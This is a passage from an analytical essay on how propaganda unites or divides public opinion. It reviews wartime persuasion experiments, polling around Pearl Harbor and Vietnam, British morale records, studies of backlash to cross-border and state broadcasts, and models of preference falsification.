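Hovland's team called this the "sleeper effect". It may happen because people distrust a message at first because of who sent it, then forget the sender and remember the argument. The army study had only one source, so it could not test this explanation. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles and attributed them to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy source changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

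If that explanation is right, people who distrust the government may move towards its position later than everyone else, and a survey taken just after a broadcast would exaggerate the lasting gap between the two groups. The army researchers suggested instead that delayed changes occur mainly among people already inclined to accept the opinion, in which case the gap would grow with time. The film study did not establish which pattern is more common, so a campaign's immediate effect on how divided opinion is remains an unreliable guide to its later effect.

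### One side or both

Another army experiment bears more directly on polarisation. In early 1945 the army worried that soldiers would expect the war to end almost as soon as Germany was beaten. The researchers recorded two versions of a radio talk arguing that Japan would fight on for at least two more years. One version gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of Japan's army. The other added a few minutes on reasons to expect a short one, such as American naval superiority.

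Of the experiment's 625 participants, 214 heard each version and a control group of 197 heard neither. Hovland and his colleagues compared each man's estimate with one he had given before the talk. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1954) includes their report on the experiment.

On average the two versions worked equally well. The share of men who expected the war with Japan to last more than a year and a half after Germany's defeat rose from a little over a third to 59 percent in both groups, and barely changed in the control group. But the two versions persuaded different kinds of men. The table gives the net share who shifted towards expecting a longer war.

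| Group of men | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a shorter war | 36% | 48% |
| Had already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |
| Had not finished high school and already expected a long war | 64% | −3% |

The one-sided and two-sided talks argued for the same conclusion and had the same average effect. But the one-sided talk had more influence on men who already agreed with it, which tends to push groups apart, while the two-sided talk had more influence on men who disagreed, which tends to bring groups together.

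The small negative figure in the last row suggests that the two-sided talk may have slightly weakened the views of less educated men who already agreed, perhaps because the army gave them counterarguments they had not thought of. A sender who knew each man's schooling and starting opinion could have chosen the more persuasive version for him, and AI personalisation makes this kind of matching easy.

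These figures show how many men changed their views, but not by how much. The topic also helped the army, since few soldiers had political commitments that depended on the length of the Pacific war, and the talk probably met less resistance than a partisan message would have. The men had good reason to believe an official forecast, though this one proved wrong when Japan surrendered little more than three months after Germany.

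### American opinion before and after Pearl Harbor

Experiments on single messages can't explain why whole countries seemed to unite. For that, researchers have had to go back to the polls.

In mid-1941, only about a fifth of Americans told Gallup they would vote to enter the war against Germany and Italy. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and in a Gallup poll later that month, 97 percent approved of Congress's decision to declare war on Japan, a disagreement index of about 0.03. The government's main domestic propaganda office, the Office of War Information, did not produce this near-unanimity, because Roosevelt only created the office the following June. Congress cut most of the money for the office's domestic work in 1943, and support for the war held. This is evidence against a large role for official propaganda, although film studios, advertisers and newspapers continued to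 promote the war on their own.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that events such as the attack don't by themselves determine whether a public unites. In *In Time of War* (2009), he reanalysed American polls from the 1930s and 1940s. Pollsters at the time let interviewers choose whom to question as long as they filled certain quotas. This left some groups badly underrepresented, so Berinsky reweighted the answers to match the population. He then compared supporters and opponents of Roosevelt at different levels of political knowledge.

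Before Pearl Harbor, poorly informed supporters and opponents of Roosevelt gave fairly similar answers about American involvement in the war. The gap was much wider among well-informed people, because Roosevelt's supporters had followed him towards intervention and his opponents hadn't. Both groups had read about the same German victories. If events alone had shaped opinion, well-informed people should have agreed more than poorly informed people.

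After Pearl Harbor, Republican and Democratic leaders both backed the war, and the gap in opinion between informed members of the two camps narrowed. Support then stayed high while American deaths rose towards 400,000. Berinsky concludes that the public divides or unites as its leaders do, and that the course of the fighting has little direct effect.

But leaders also respond to events. Republican leaders stopped opposing intervention because Japan had attacked. The polls are good evidence that party leaders' positions shape how people react to a war, but they can't show that the public would have stayed divided if the leaders had kept arguing after Pearl Harbor. The attack alone may have been enough to persuade both the leaders and the public.

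Near-unanimity about the war also harmed some Americans. In early 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. In a national poll that March, 93 percent approved of moving Japanese who were not citizens, a disagreement index below 0.07, and 59 percent approved of moving those who were citizens. People in the camps would presumably have answered very differently.

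### Why Vietnam divided the same country

In August 1964 Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam with only two votes against. John Zaller, whose model of how people receive and accept messages also fits opinion when one side has a monopoly on those messages, compared American surveys from 1964 and 1970. In 1964, people who paid more attention to politics were more likely to support the war, whether they were generally hawkish or dovish. By 1970, attentive hawks were still more likely to support the war than inattentive ones, but attentive doves were less likely to support it than inattentive doves. Zaller calls the earlier pattern a "mainstream" effect and the later one a "polarization" effect.

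As prominent politicians and commentators turned against the war, attentive doves could hear the case against it from people they trusted. The administration kept campaigning, and in November 1967 it brought its commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, home to assure the country that the war was going well. Between August 1965 and August 1968, the share of Americans who told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake rose from 24 to 53 percent. Leaving out people with no opinion, the disagreement index rose from 0.20 to 0.24. So both the spread of opinion and the gap between attentive hawks and doves increased while the government was trying to build support.

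John Mueller, another political scientist, thought the fighting mattered more. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), he found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. The Second World War doesn't fit this pattern, because far more Americans died in it and support remained high. Still, deaths in Vietnam were one reason politicians turned against the war, so Mueller's explanation and Zaller's may describe different stages of the same process.

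Neither comparison suggests that censorship alone can maintain public support for a war. In the Second World War, American censors withheld photographs of dead American soldiers until 1943, then began releasing some because officials feared the public was growing complacent. They evidently didn't expect the pictures to break support for the war. The army imposed formal censorship on reporters in Korea from late 1950, and support fell anyway, roughly as it later did during the largely uncensored Vietnam War.

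### British morale

Britain had many of the conditions for consolidation at once. It had a Ministry of Information, a censored press and a single broadcaster. From May 1940 the main parties governed together, and from September German bombers attacked British cities.

*Half the Battle* (Mackay, 2002) describes how the ministry, desperate to know how people were coping, had its Home Intelligence Division monitor rumours and complaints almost obsessively for the first two years. By October 1941 the division's director, Stephen Taylor, had decided that morale was better judged by what people did than by what they thought or said. Mass-Observation, a research organisation that also reported to the ministry, likewise came to define morale partly by hard work and readiness for sacrifice.

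These measure endurance, not agreement. A factory worker who despised the government and resented the middle class could have excellent morale by Taylor's standard if she turned up for every shift. The records are therefore much better evidence that Britons endured the war than that they came to think alike.

Historians have disagreed about how united the country was. For decades after 1945, most followed Richard Titmuss, whose official history found that evacuation and bombing had not caused the panic the government expected. Later writers pointed to looting, strikes, black markets and class hostility. In Mackay's summary, Travis Crosby found that evacuating city children worsened relations between working-class families and their middle-class hosts, and Steven Fielding argued that comradeship during the Blitz was stronger within classes than between them. Mackay thinks this revision went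 too far. Several recent historians agree, citing opinion polls, by-elections and the large number of volunteers.

Some of this dispute arises because people use "unity" to mean both a shared will to win and closeness between classes. Almost everyone could want to defeat Germany while the classes kept their distance or even came to like each other less. There is strong evidence of a common will to win, but the evidence about class relations is mixed and consists largely of selected examples, so it can't show whether the gap between classes grew or shrank.

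It is also hard to say how much the propaganda contributed. Mackay explains British morale partly by control of the news and appeals to patriotism, but also by air-raid shelters, fair food rationing, better wages, entertainment and the promise of social reform after the war. Most of these reached the whole country, so there is no comparison group. The bombing varied from place to place. Tom Harrisson, a founder of Mass-Observation, concluded from its records that raids reduced people's will to carry on for no more than a few days. But the records don't include a measure of political opinion that would show whether bombed cities became more united than others.

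The agreement soon proved narrow once the war in Europe ended. Gallup found in May 1945 that 83 percent of Britons approved of Winston Churchill as prime minister. In July, his Conservatives lost the general election to Labour in a landslide, with about 40 percent of the vote to Labour's 48.

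## When the same broadcast moves people in opposite directions

In most of the campaigns described so far, the people who changed their minds moved towards the message, though some groups moved further than others. Propaganda would divide a country much more if one broadcast won over part of its audience and drove another part away. Researchers have found signs of this in Nazi Germany, Ukraine, Croatia and Turkey. Others have looked for backlash in survey experiments, mostly in the United States, and have rarely found it.

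### How a message can backfire

A listener who doesn't trust a broadcaster can ignore it. To move away from the message, the listener must also believe that the broadcaster is more likely to make a claim when the claim is false than when it is true.

Take an invented channel that is either honest, and always tells the truth, or dishonest, and always states the opposite. With *p* for how likely a listener thinks a claim is before hearing it, and *t* for how likely the listener thinks it is that the channel is honest:

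belief after hearing the claim = *pt* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)]

A listener who is undecided about the claim (*p* = 0.5) ends up 80 percent sure it is true if *t* is 0.8, and 20 percent sure if *t* is 0.2. If *t* is 0.5, the listener's belief doesn't change.

The two listeners can move in opposite directions even if they start with equal trust in the channel and both reason correctly. Suppose both think the channel is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, but one is 90 percent sure that the economy is improving and the other thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of it. When the channel announces that the economy is improving, the optimist becomes 90 percent sure that the channel is honest, and the pessimist 90 percent sure that it is dishonest. The next evening, the channel accuses a neighbouring country of planning an attack, a subject on which neither listener has a view. The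 optimist becomes 90 percent sure that the accusation is true, and the pessimist 90 percent sure that it is false.

Real effects should be much weaker, because real channels aren't perfectly honest or perfectly dishonest. A listener who thinks state television would praise the government whatever happened learns nothing from the praise and shouldn't change their opinion.

People can also trust the same report and disagree about what follows from it. *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion* (Baysan 2022) describes a survey taken in Turkey before a 2017 referendum on giving the president more power. Most people in both camps agreed that the fall of the lira had hurt them, but most opposition supporters blamed the government, while most government supporters blamed threats from abroad. News of a further fall gives opposition supporters a reason to restrain the president and government supporters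 a reason to strengthen him.

A third possibility is that people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and said afterwards that its view had grown stronger.

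### German radio before and after Hitler took power

German radio carried little politics until the end of the 1920s, when the government introduced political news slanted in its own favour. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations campaigned for the Nazis in the five weeks before the 5 March election. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse reception to estimate how each kind of broadcast affected the Nazi vote. The final two columns apply the disagreement index to these estimates, treating each election as a vote for or against the Nazis.

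| Election | Nazi vote without the broadcasts (estimated) | Actual Nazi vote | Index without | Index with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930, pro-government radio | 22.3% | 18.2% | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| March 1933, pro-Nazi radio | 41.0% | 43.9% | 0.242 | 0.246 |

On this measure, pro-government radio consolidated opinion against the Nazis in 1930, and Nazi radio polarised it very slightly in 1933. But the index measures only the spread of opinion, so its rise of 0.004 in 1933 doesn't show what was at stake. If all the voters that radio won over had otherwise backed opposition parties, the Nazis and their nationalist ally would have had about 49 percent of the vote without radio, instead of 52. Some of those voters would probably have chosen the ally anyway, so we can't say that radio produced the majority. The government had also suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, and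 Nazi stormtroopers were attacking its opponents. Still, the broadcasts helped a party that ended German democracy within months.

Like other estimates based on signal coverage, these figures also leave out people who heard the message second-hand.

The election results are net changes, so they can't show whether Nazi radio drove anyone away. Evidence on that question comes from the years after 1933, when Germany no longer held competitive elections. For those years, Adena and colleagues studied what ordinary Germans did to Jews, including denouncing them to the authorities. On average, radio propaganda increased denunciations and other antisemitic acts. But the effect depended on a place's history of antisemitism, which they judged by such things as whether its people had massacred Jews during the Black Death. Radio was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong. Where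 it had been weak, radio reduced antisemitic acts, so places with better reception saw fewer of them than similar places with worse reception.

The first half of this result fits Lazarsfeld and Merton's idea that propaganda works by steering attitudes people already have. But they would have expected towns with little antisemitism to stay as they were, so the reversal there is harder to explain. Perhaps the crudeness of the broadcasts repelled people or made them realize what a denunciation could lead to. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they record acts in each town, not individuals' opinions. Towns with little history of antisemitism may also have differed from others in ways that affected how they reacted to Nazi radio. Still, the result shows that Nazi radio increased the difference between towns, even with no legal rival and a police state behind it.

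### Russian television in Ukraine

In early 2014 Ukraine's President Viktor Yanukovych fled, Russia annexed Crimea, and a Russian-backed separatist conflict began in the east. Ukraine held a presidential election that May and a parliamentary one in October. Russian state television's coverage of these events was heavily slanted, and its analogue signal reached across the border into Ukraine. Because of the terrain, some Ukrainian settlements received a clear picture while others nearby received none.

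Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used this difference to measure how Russian television affected votes and attitudes. They found that it substantially raised the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The effect was largest among voters with strong pro-Russian views, and weaker and "to some degree even counter-effective" among those with strong pro-Western views. In a summary for a general audience, they wrote that voters who were already negative about Russia were either unaffected or put off.

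The study measured prior belief by support for pro-Russian candidates in earlier elections. The pattern appeared both in precinct election results and in a survey of individuals. The survey also showed that attitudes had changed, so the channel did more than persuade people who already agreed with it to vote. But people in these places could often watch Russian television before 2014 too, so their earlier votes may partly reflect earlier broadcasts.

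Average support for pro-Russian candidates rose because the border region had historically voted for them. In a region with fewer pro-Russian voters, the same broadcast could have had no average effect, or a negative one. In the invented example below, the broadcast raises support for a pro-Russian candidate by 10 points among pro-Russian voters and lowers it by 5 points among pro-Western voters.

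| | Pro-Russian voters | Pro-Western voters | Town that is 70% pro-Russian | Town that is 30% pro-Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 10% | 45% | 25% |
| After | 70% | 5% | 50.5% | 24.5% |

The gap between the two kinds of voter grows from 50 to 65 points in both towns. Someone who saw only the totals would call the broadcast a success in the first town and a failure in the second.

The gap would also grow if pro-Western voters didn't move at all. Backlash makes a message more divisive, but a message can divide people without it by persuading only those who already sympathize. This matters because the evidence that Russian television worked better on sympathetic viewers is much firmer than the evidence that it repelled the rest.

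### Serbian radio in Croatia

Croatia fought Serbian forces from 1991 to 1995, and about 20,000 people died. More than a decade later, people in Croatian villages near the border could pick up Serbian public radio, whose official mission was to strengthen Serbian national identity. The station broadcast to Serbs in Serbia, but Croats understand the language. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied how listening affected them.

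Many Croats within range of Serbian radio listened to it. Where an ordinary radio could pick up the signal, 87 percent of people interviewed in the street knew they could receive it. Of everyone who said they could receive it, 78 percent listened at least occasionally and half listened several times a month. According to the version DellaVigna and colleagues published in 2014, most listened for the non-political programmes. Croatian media experts mentioned singers from the Yugoslav era as an attraction.

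The researchers used an ordinary receiver to test reception of the station in 139 villages, and calculated signal strength for all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. In the 2007 parliamentary election, villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists, the politicians most hostile to Serbs. The moderate nationalist party lost votes, and in some of the estimates the Social Democrats gained, which would mean that voters moved in both directions. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common in the centres of villages with reception. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect, and neither did two popular Croatian stations. This makes it less likely that the villages with good reception were already more nationalistic.

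The implied persuasion rate is only 3 to 4 percent, which is low compared with most media people listen to for politics. In this case, the rate measures listeners' movement away from the station's view rather than toward it.

DellaVigna and colleagues also ran an experiment with 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a border town that suffered badly in the war. Some heard only clips from Croatian stations, while others heard Croatian clips mixed with either Serbian public radio or B92, a private Serbian station that is more neutral about Croats. Both mixtures increased hostility to Serbs, and public radio increased it more. Attitudes towards Bosnians and Hungarians didn't change. The researchers conclude that most of the effect came from hearing anti-Croatian rhetoric rather than from being reminded that Serbs live nearby. But each group had fewer than 30 students, so the difference between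 the two stations is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Hostility is also a fairly sensible response to such a station, because people who hear a former enemy's public broadcaster disparage their nation learn something about that enemy. The listeners in Croatia were not the intended audience, but a government that campaigns against a minority at home reaches that minority too, so a broadcast that unites the majority could make the minority more hostile in return.

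### Two kinds of campaign in Turkey

Baysan used the 2017 referendum to test for opposite effects in an experiment, though the opposition ran the campaign, not the state. Volunteers from Turkey's main opposition party went door to door in Izmir province, an opposition stronghold, asking people to vote No. Of 550 neighbourhoods, Baysan randomly assigned 100 to receive visits. In some, the volunteers talked about the president's record on the economy and terrorism, and in others they explained how the proposed changes would weaken checks on any future president. The two campaigns were meant to reach about a quarter of a million voters.

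Overall, they had no effect on the vote. But Baysan had planned from the start to look separately at four equal groups of neighbourhoods, ranked by how well the opposition had done there in 2015.

| Past vote for the opposition | Change in the No vote |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.6 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Second quarter | −3.4 points |
| Third quarter | +1.2 points |
| Highest quarter | +0.8 points |

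The two messages had similar effects. The overall No vote stayed the same, so the disagreement index for the whole area did too. But the distance between the second and third quarters grew by 4.6 points. It was still nearly as large in the 2018 presidential election, for which Baysan compared votes for and against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. By the 2019 local elections, the effect in the second quarter had shrunk, and changes in turnout could explain what was left.

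The large fall in the second quarter is hard to dismiss as chance. When Baysan randomly shuffled the assignment of neighbourhoods 10,000 times, a result that large appeared about one time in 200. The evidence for gains in the other two quarters is weaker, since results that large would appear by chance roughly 6 to 11 times in 100, depending on the method. The neighbourhoods where the opposition was weakest showed no clear effect, although one would expect the strongest backlash there. Baysan suggests that some unusually small neighbourhoods may have distorted that result.

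The Turkish government's own propaganda had a more mixed effect in two online experiments. In late 2022, researchers showed 2,312 Turks either pictures of nature or a three-minute government video that celebrated national unity from Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016. The second experiment, with 3,974 people during a heated election campaign in the spring of 2023, added another patriotic video.

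After watching the video, people who were unlikely to vote for Erdoğan became more anxious and angrier, with anger rising by 0.45 to 0.50 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people). His supporters showed no consistent change in anxiety, but their sense of belonging to society rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. Opponents' sense of belonging also rose, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps because many of them are patriots too.

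In the first experiment, the video also made opponents less willing to join a protest against the government, but this effect mostly disappeared during the election campaign. The answers about protest need some caution, because at least half of the opponents who saw a government video thought the government was running the survey, compared with less than a fifth of those who saw nature pictures. The questions came straight after the video, so the experiments can't show whether these feelings lasted. Nor do they show that anyone changed their mind about a policy. Anger at a government video is a reaction to the sender, and an angry viewer may still accept what the video says.

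### Propaganda for people who already agree

Russian state media may divide people more by keeping the government's supporters loyal than by converting anyone. In *Propaganda That Sells*, Shirikov (2024) argues that Putin often doesn't need to persuade most Russians, because they already share much of his worldview. State media can instead tell them what they like to hear, which Shirikov calls "affirmation propaganda". This builds trust that the government can draw on later, when it has bad news to explain.

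In an online experiment with more than 22,000 Russians, Shirikov presented news stories as a quiz about spotting fake news and randomly varied which outlet each story appeared to come from. Putin's supporters were more likely to believe a story when it carried the logo of a state outlet, even if the story was false. In Shirikov's surveys, majorities of Putin's supporters agreed that state outlets weren't independent, but most still thought these outlets reported the news accurately.

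When state outlets appeared to carry stories critical of Russia, Putin's supporters trusted those outlets no more than independent ones. If real audiences react the same way, a state broadcaster can't easily move its own side towards the centre, because it would lose the trust that makes it effective. This is a problem for the lone ruler in Kunievsky's model, who sometimes wants to reduce support for a policy to make it easier to drop later.

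Affirmation widens the gap between camps only if it makes supporters more extreme or stops them from moving closer to everyone else. Shirikov measured which stories people believed and didn't test for either effect. But the experiment helps explain why opposite reactions to one source could persist for years. Each side keeps hearing things that confirm its opinion of the broadcaster, like the two listeners in the invented example.

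### The reply that people move in parallel

If Coppock is right in *Persuasion in Parallel* that parallel shifts are the norm, cases like these are unusual.

The 1979 experiment on capital punishment illustrates the dispute. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students to say how much their views had changed, and people are poor judges of that. They also gave every student both studies, so no group read only one side. In later work, Andrew Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people saw and measured their opinions directly. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty tended to move in the direction of the evidence they were given. Similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage didn't produce backlash either.

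Political adverts show much the same thing. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 of them, mostly from the 2016 American presidential campaign, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average advert changed the vote by about 0.7 percentage points, and its effect varied little between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of false political claims on 52 topics and found almost no sign that reading a correction made people more convinced of the false claim.

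Coppock allows that people may move towards the position in an unwelcome message while thinking worse of the person who delivers it. If so, the anger of Erdoğan's opponents is compatible with parallel persuasion, and propaganda could make opposing camps dislike each other more without moving their opinions apart.

Most of these experiments took place online in the United States, lasted minutes and used sources that few participants feared. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) tested the argument under much harder conditions in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*. For seven months in 2021 and 2022, they had Turks follow news outlets from the other political side. The study had 4,720 participants, including a control group. Those assigned to an outlet followed it on social media, received its headlines through an app each week, and could earn rewards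 by answering monthly quizzes about the news.

| | Government opponents given pro-government news | Government supporters given anti-government news |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the ruling party (five-point scale) | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Intention to vote for the ruling party | +5 points | −6 points |
| Intention to vote for the opposition | −6 points | no effect |
| Still visible a year later | yes | no |

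Both groups' views moved towards those in the news they had been given. People with strong party loyalties read less of this news, but Bowles and colleagues found some evidence that when they did read it, it persuaded them about as much as it persuaded other readers. Trust in the other side's outlets also rose.

This is strong evidence that people in a polarised autocracy do not automatically reject state-aligned media. It is weaker evidence on whether such media would unite a country. In the experiment, the two camps moved closer because each read the other's news. A state campaign gives everyone the government's side, so the distance between the camps also depends on how far the government's supporters move. Bowles and colleagues assigned only a small part of the sample to read news from their own side and left that group out of the main estimates.

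The participants had also volunteered in response to adverts, and the quizzes gave them a reason to keep reading. People who would switch off a broadcast in disgust are less likely to join such a study.

### Why the results conflict

| Message | Sender | Exposure | What researchers measured | Reaction of people least inclined to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi radio after 1933 | Own government | Years | Denunciations and other antisemitic acts, by place | Fewer such acts |
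| Russian television in Ukraine | Hostile neighbour | Months or longer | Votes by precinct, survey answers | Little change or some backlash |
| Serbian radio in Croatia | Former enemy | Years | Votes by village | More votes for extreme nationalists |
| Door-to-door campaign in Izmir | Rival party | One visit | Votes by neighbourhood | Backlash in the second quarter only |
| Turkish government videos | Own government | Three minutes | Individuals' feelings and intentions | Anger and anxiety, but more belonging |
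| Pro-government news in Turkey | Outlets of the other side | Seven months | Individuals' views | Moved towards the government |
| American adverts and arguments | Campaigns and others | Minutes | Individuals' views | Moved towards the message |

The clearest cases of backlash warrant some suspicion because they come from data on places rather than individuals. Ukraine is the main exception, because the survey of individuals there showed the same pattern as the precinct results.

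Apart from small changes in turnout, the fall in the No vote in Izmir must have come from people who would otherwise have voted No. It looks like a reaction by government supporters against the opposition's volunteers, but those supporters were going to vote Yes anyway, and becoming more determined to do so wouldn't change the count. Baysan's figures imply that about 64 percent of voters in the second quarter would have voted No without the campaign. The campaign therefore drove away potential allies in areas where the opposition was weaker.

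Baysan's explanation is that some people voted for the opposition because of their religion or social identity, even though they agreed with most of their neighbours that the country needed a strong leader. The visits made them think about presidential power, and they then voted the way their neighbours did. If this is right, the gap between neighbourhoods grew because people began voting on a view they already held, not because those who disagreed with the message became more opposed to it.

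Data on places are still useful when votes move in opposite directions. A parallel shift in people's underlying views can change votes by very different amounts from place to place, because some places have more people close to changing sides. But it can't raise a vote in one place and lower it in another. So if the opposite movements in Germany and Izmir are real, at least some people there didn't move in parallel.

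The political setting might matter, but a weak democracy isn't enough to cause backlash. Baysan points out that most studies of votes find similar effects across the population, and that the exceptions come from weak democracies. Yet the Izmir campaign and the seven-month news experiment gave opposite results in the same country under the same president, four to five years apart.

The results don't vary consistently with the length of exposure either. After four months, the Turks reading pro-government news liked the ruling party somewhat less than before, but by the end of the seven months this had reversed. This suggests that researchers running a short study could mistake an early reaction for a lasting one. In Izmir, though, a single visit seems to have had effects for at least a year, and Serbian radio was still provoking Croatian listeners more than a decade after the war.

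The sender and the content seem to explain more. Serbian radio disparaged its Croatian listeners' nation, and Russian television took the side of a country that had just seized part of Ukraine. In Turkey, by contrast, Bowles and colleagues classified about 150,000 news stories and found that pro-government outlets covered more subjects than their anti-government rivals and sometimes ran stories unfavourable to the government. Readers came to find these outlets more varied and entertaining. A hostile audience may be willing to read a biased newspaper that covers other subjects well, but less willing to listen to a station that calls it the enemy. The Izmir case doesn't fit this account well, because the volunteers were trained to be friendly and insulted nobody.

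Even if backlash is rare, a broadcast may move some people more than others, which is much harder to test. If an experiment is just large enough to detect an average effect, it needs about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between two equal camps, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half that size. An advert that moves the average vote by 0.7 points might move its own side by 0.9 and the other side by 0.5, and few experiments could detect that difference. The difference hardly matters after one advert, but state television reaches the same people every night for years, and no experiment has run long enough to show whether such differences add up.

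## Public agreement, private belief and action

A propaganda campaign can change what people believe, say and do, and it can change one of these without changing the others. One citizen hears the state's case for a war and comes to think the war is just. Another has doubts but tells an interviewer that it is just, because that seems the safe answer. A third never gives an opinion and reports for duty when called up.

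Studies of propaganda often measure only one of public agreement, private belief and action, and call it opinion. A vote in a secret ballot comes closest to belief. An answer to an interviewer shows what someone is willing to say, which in a dictatorship may differ from what they believe. Denunciations in Nazi Germany were actions, and someone could denounce a neighbour out of spite or greed without caring about the ideology. If a government gets everyone to say the same thing, they may still disagree in private as much as before.

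### How a divided public can look unanimous

In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that Iran was stable and the Shah's position very secure. Sixteen months later the Shah fled the country. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) shows that almost everyone made the same mistake. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a new host country because his permission to stay in France would run out in the spring.

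The economist Kuran explains such surprises by distinguishing a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Preference falsification is expressing a preference in public that differs from the private one. In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation and integrity when they decide which side to take openly. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the number of people already on that side. Integrity matters because living a lie is unpleasant. People ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, since one person's declaration makes almost no difference.

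Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Let *x* be a person's private leaning, on a scale from 0 (government) to 1 (opposition), and let *S* be the share of people who openly back the opposition.

value of openly backing the opposition = *S* + *x*

value of openly backing the government = (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*)

The two are equal when *S* is 1 − *x*. Someone with a leaning of 0.7 will therefore join the opposition once 30 percent of the public has done so. Suppose a country has ten citizens.

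| Citizen | Private leaning (*x*) | Joins once open opponents reach |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 10% |
| C | 0.8 | 20% |
| D | 0.7 | 30% |
| E and F | 0.6 | 40% |
| G | 0.4 | 60% |
| H | 0.3 | 70% |
| I and J | 0.1 | 90% |

Six of the ten privately prefer the opposition, which gives a disagreement index of 0.24. But nobody is willing to be the first to say so, so all ten support the government in public, and the index for their public positions is zero. Then an official insults A, whose leaning rises from 0.9 to 1. A is now willing to protest alone, and does. A's protest is enough to make B join, B's is enough to make C join, and so on until eight people openly oppose the government.

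Public opinion has gone from unanimous support to 80 percent opposition, although only A's private view has changed, and only slightly. G and H are now falsifying their preferences in the other direction, opposing the government in public while still preferring it in private. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters switched sides in the same way as his defeat became more likely, while others held out at great risk.

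If C's leaning had been 0.7 instead of 0.8, the protest would have stopped with A and B. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe the same fragility in a well-known model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which groups of 100 people with nearly identical average thresholds end up with very different numbers of protesters. This fragility makes Kuran's theory hard to test, because if private opinion is hidden and tiny differences decide the outcome, the theory fits a sudden collapse and decades of calm equally well. The theory does show that a long period of public agreement is poor evidence of private agreement.

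Governments can keep such a public silent without changing anyone's mind. In the example, a punishment worth 0.2 to anyone who openly opposes the government would raise every threshold by ten points, and A would have stayed silent despite the insult. Propaganda could have a similar effect, because people in Kuran's model respond to the share of opponents they expect. A broadcaster only has to convince them that the opposition is small or that the state is strong.

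### Propaganda as a show of strength

Every evening, Chinese state television broadcasts the news programme *Xinwen Lianbo*, which many viewers dislike and ridicule. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang argues that such crude messages can be useful to a government even if they persuade nobody. Imposing them on a whole country takes money and organisation, so viewers learn that the state has plenty of both. Suppose a viewer thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong state would have a 90 percent chance of filling every channel with praise for its leader, while a weak one would have a 30 percent chance. Seeing the praise on every channel makes the viewer 75 percent sure that the state is strong, whatever they think of the leader.

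Huang tested this in April 2016 with 598 people recruited from a Chinese crowd-work site. One group read a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan pledging state television's absolute loyalty to the Communist Party. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand for such loyalty. A third group read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a New Year television gala that many Chinese had mocked. A control group read nothing. Everyone then gave their views of the country and its government, and said how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a common code phrase for a protest.

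| Message | Opinion of country and government (0 to 5) | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Report on the gala | −0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.06 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.07 |

The messages made people think worse of the government and less willing to do anything about it. Huang also compared people with more and less education, political interest, national pride and belief in strong government. Every subgroup thought worse of the regime after at least one message, and none became more favourable. The backlash didn't push the regime's likely supporters and critics in opposite directions.

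The participants were mostly young and well educated, and the groups were so small that the separate protest results for the poem and the gala are only weak evidence. Willingness to protest was also self-reported, and people who had just been reminded of the state's power may have been more careful about what they told a stranger. But general caution should also have made them praise the government, and they criticised it more.

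Another Chinese experiment, *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, suggests that an important way political videos affect behaviour is by changing what people think others find acceptable to say. Nationalist videos supporting a law reduced the share of participants willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from about 11 percent. Videos criticising the law raised it by 6.6 points. In a follow-up, the videos had no effect on this willingness when the researchers told participants how widely other people disapproved of the law's critics.

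The appearance of agreement can also change what people actually believe. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) found in *Endogenous Popularity* that Russians who read that Putin had become less popular supported him less themselves, and indirect questioning suggested that their answers were sincere. If so, a government that gets people to recite the same opinion may persuade some of those who hear others recite it.

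### Hate radio in Rwanda

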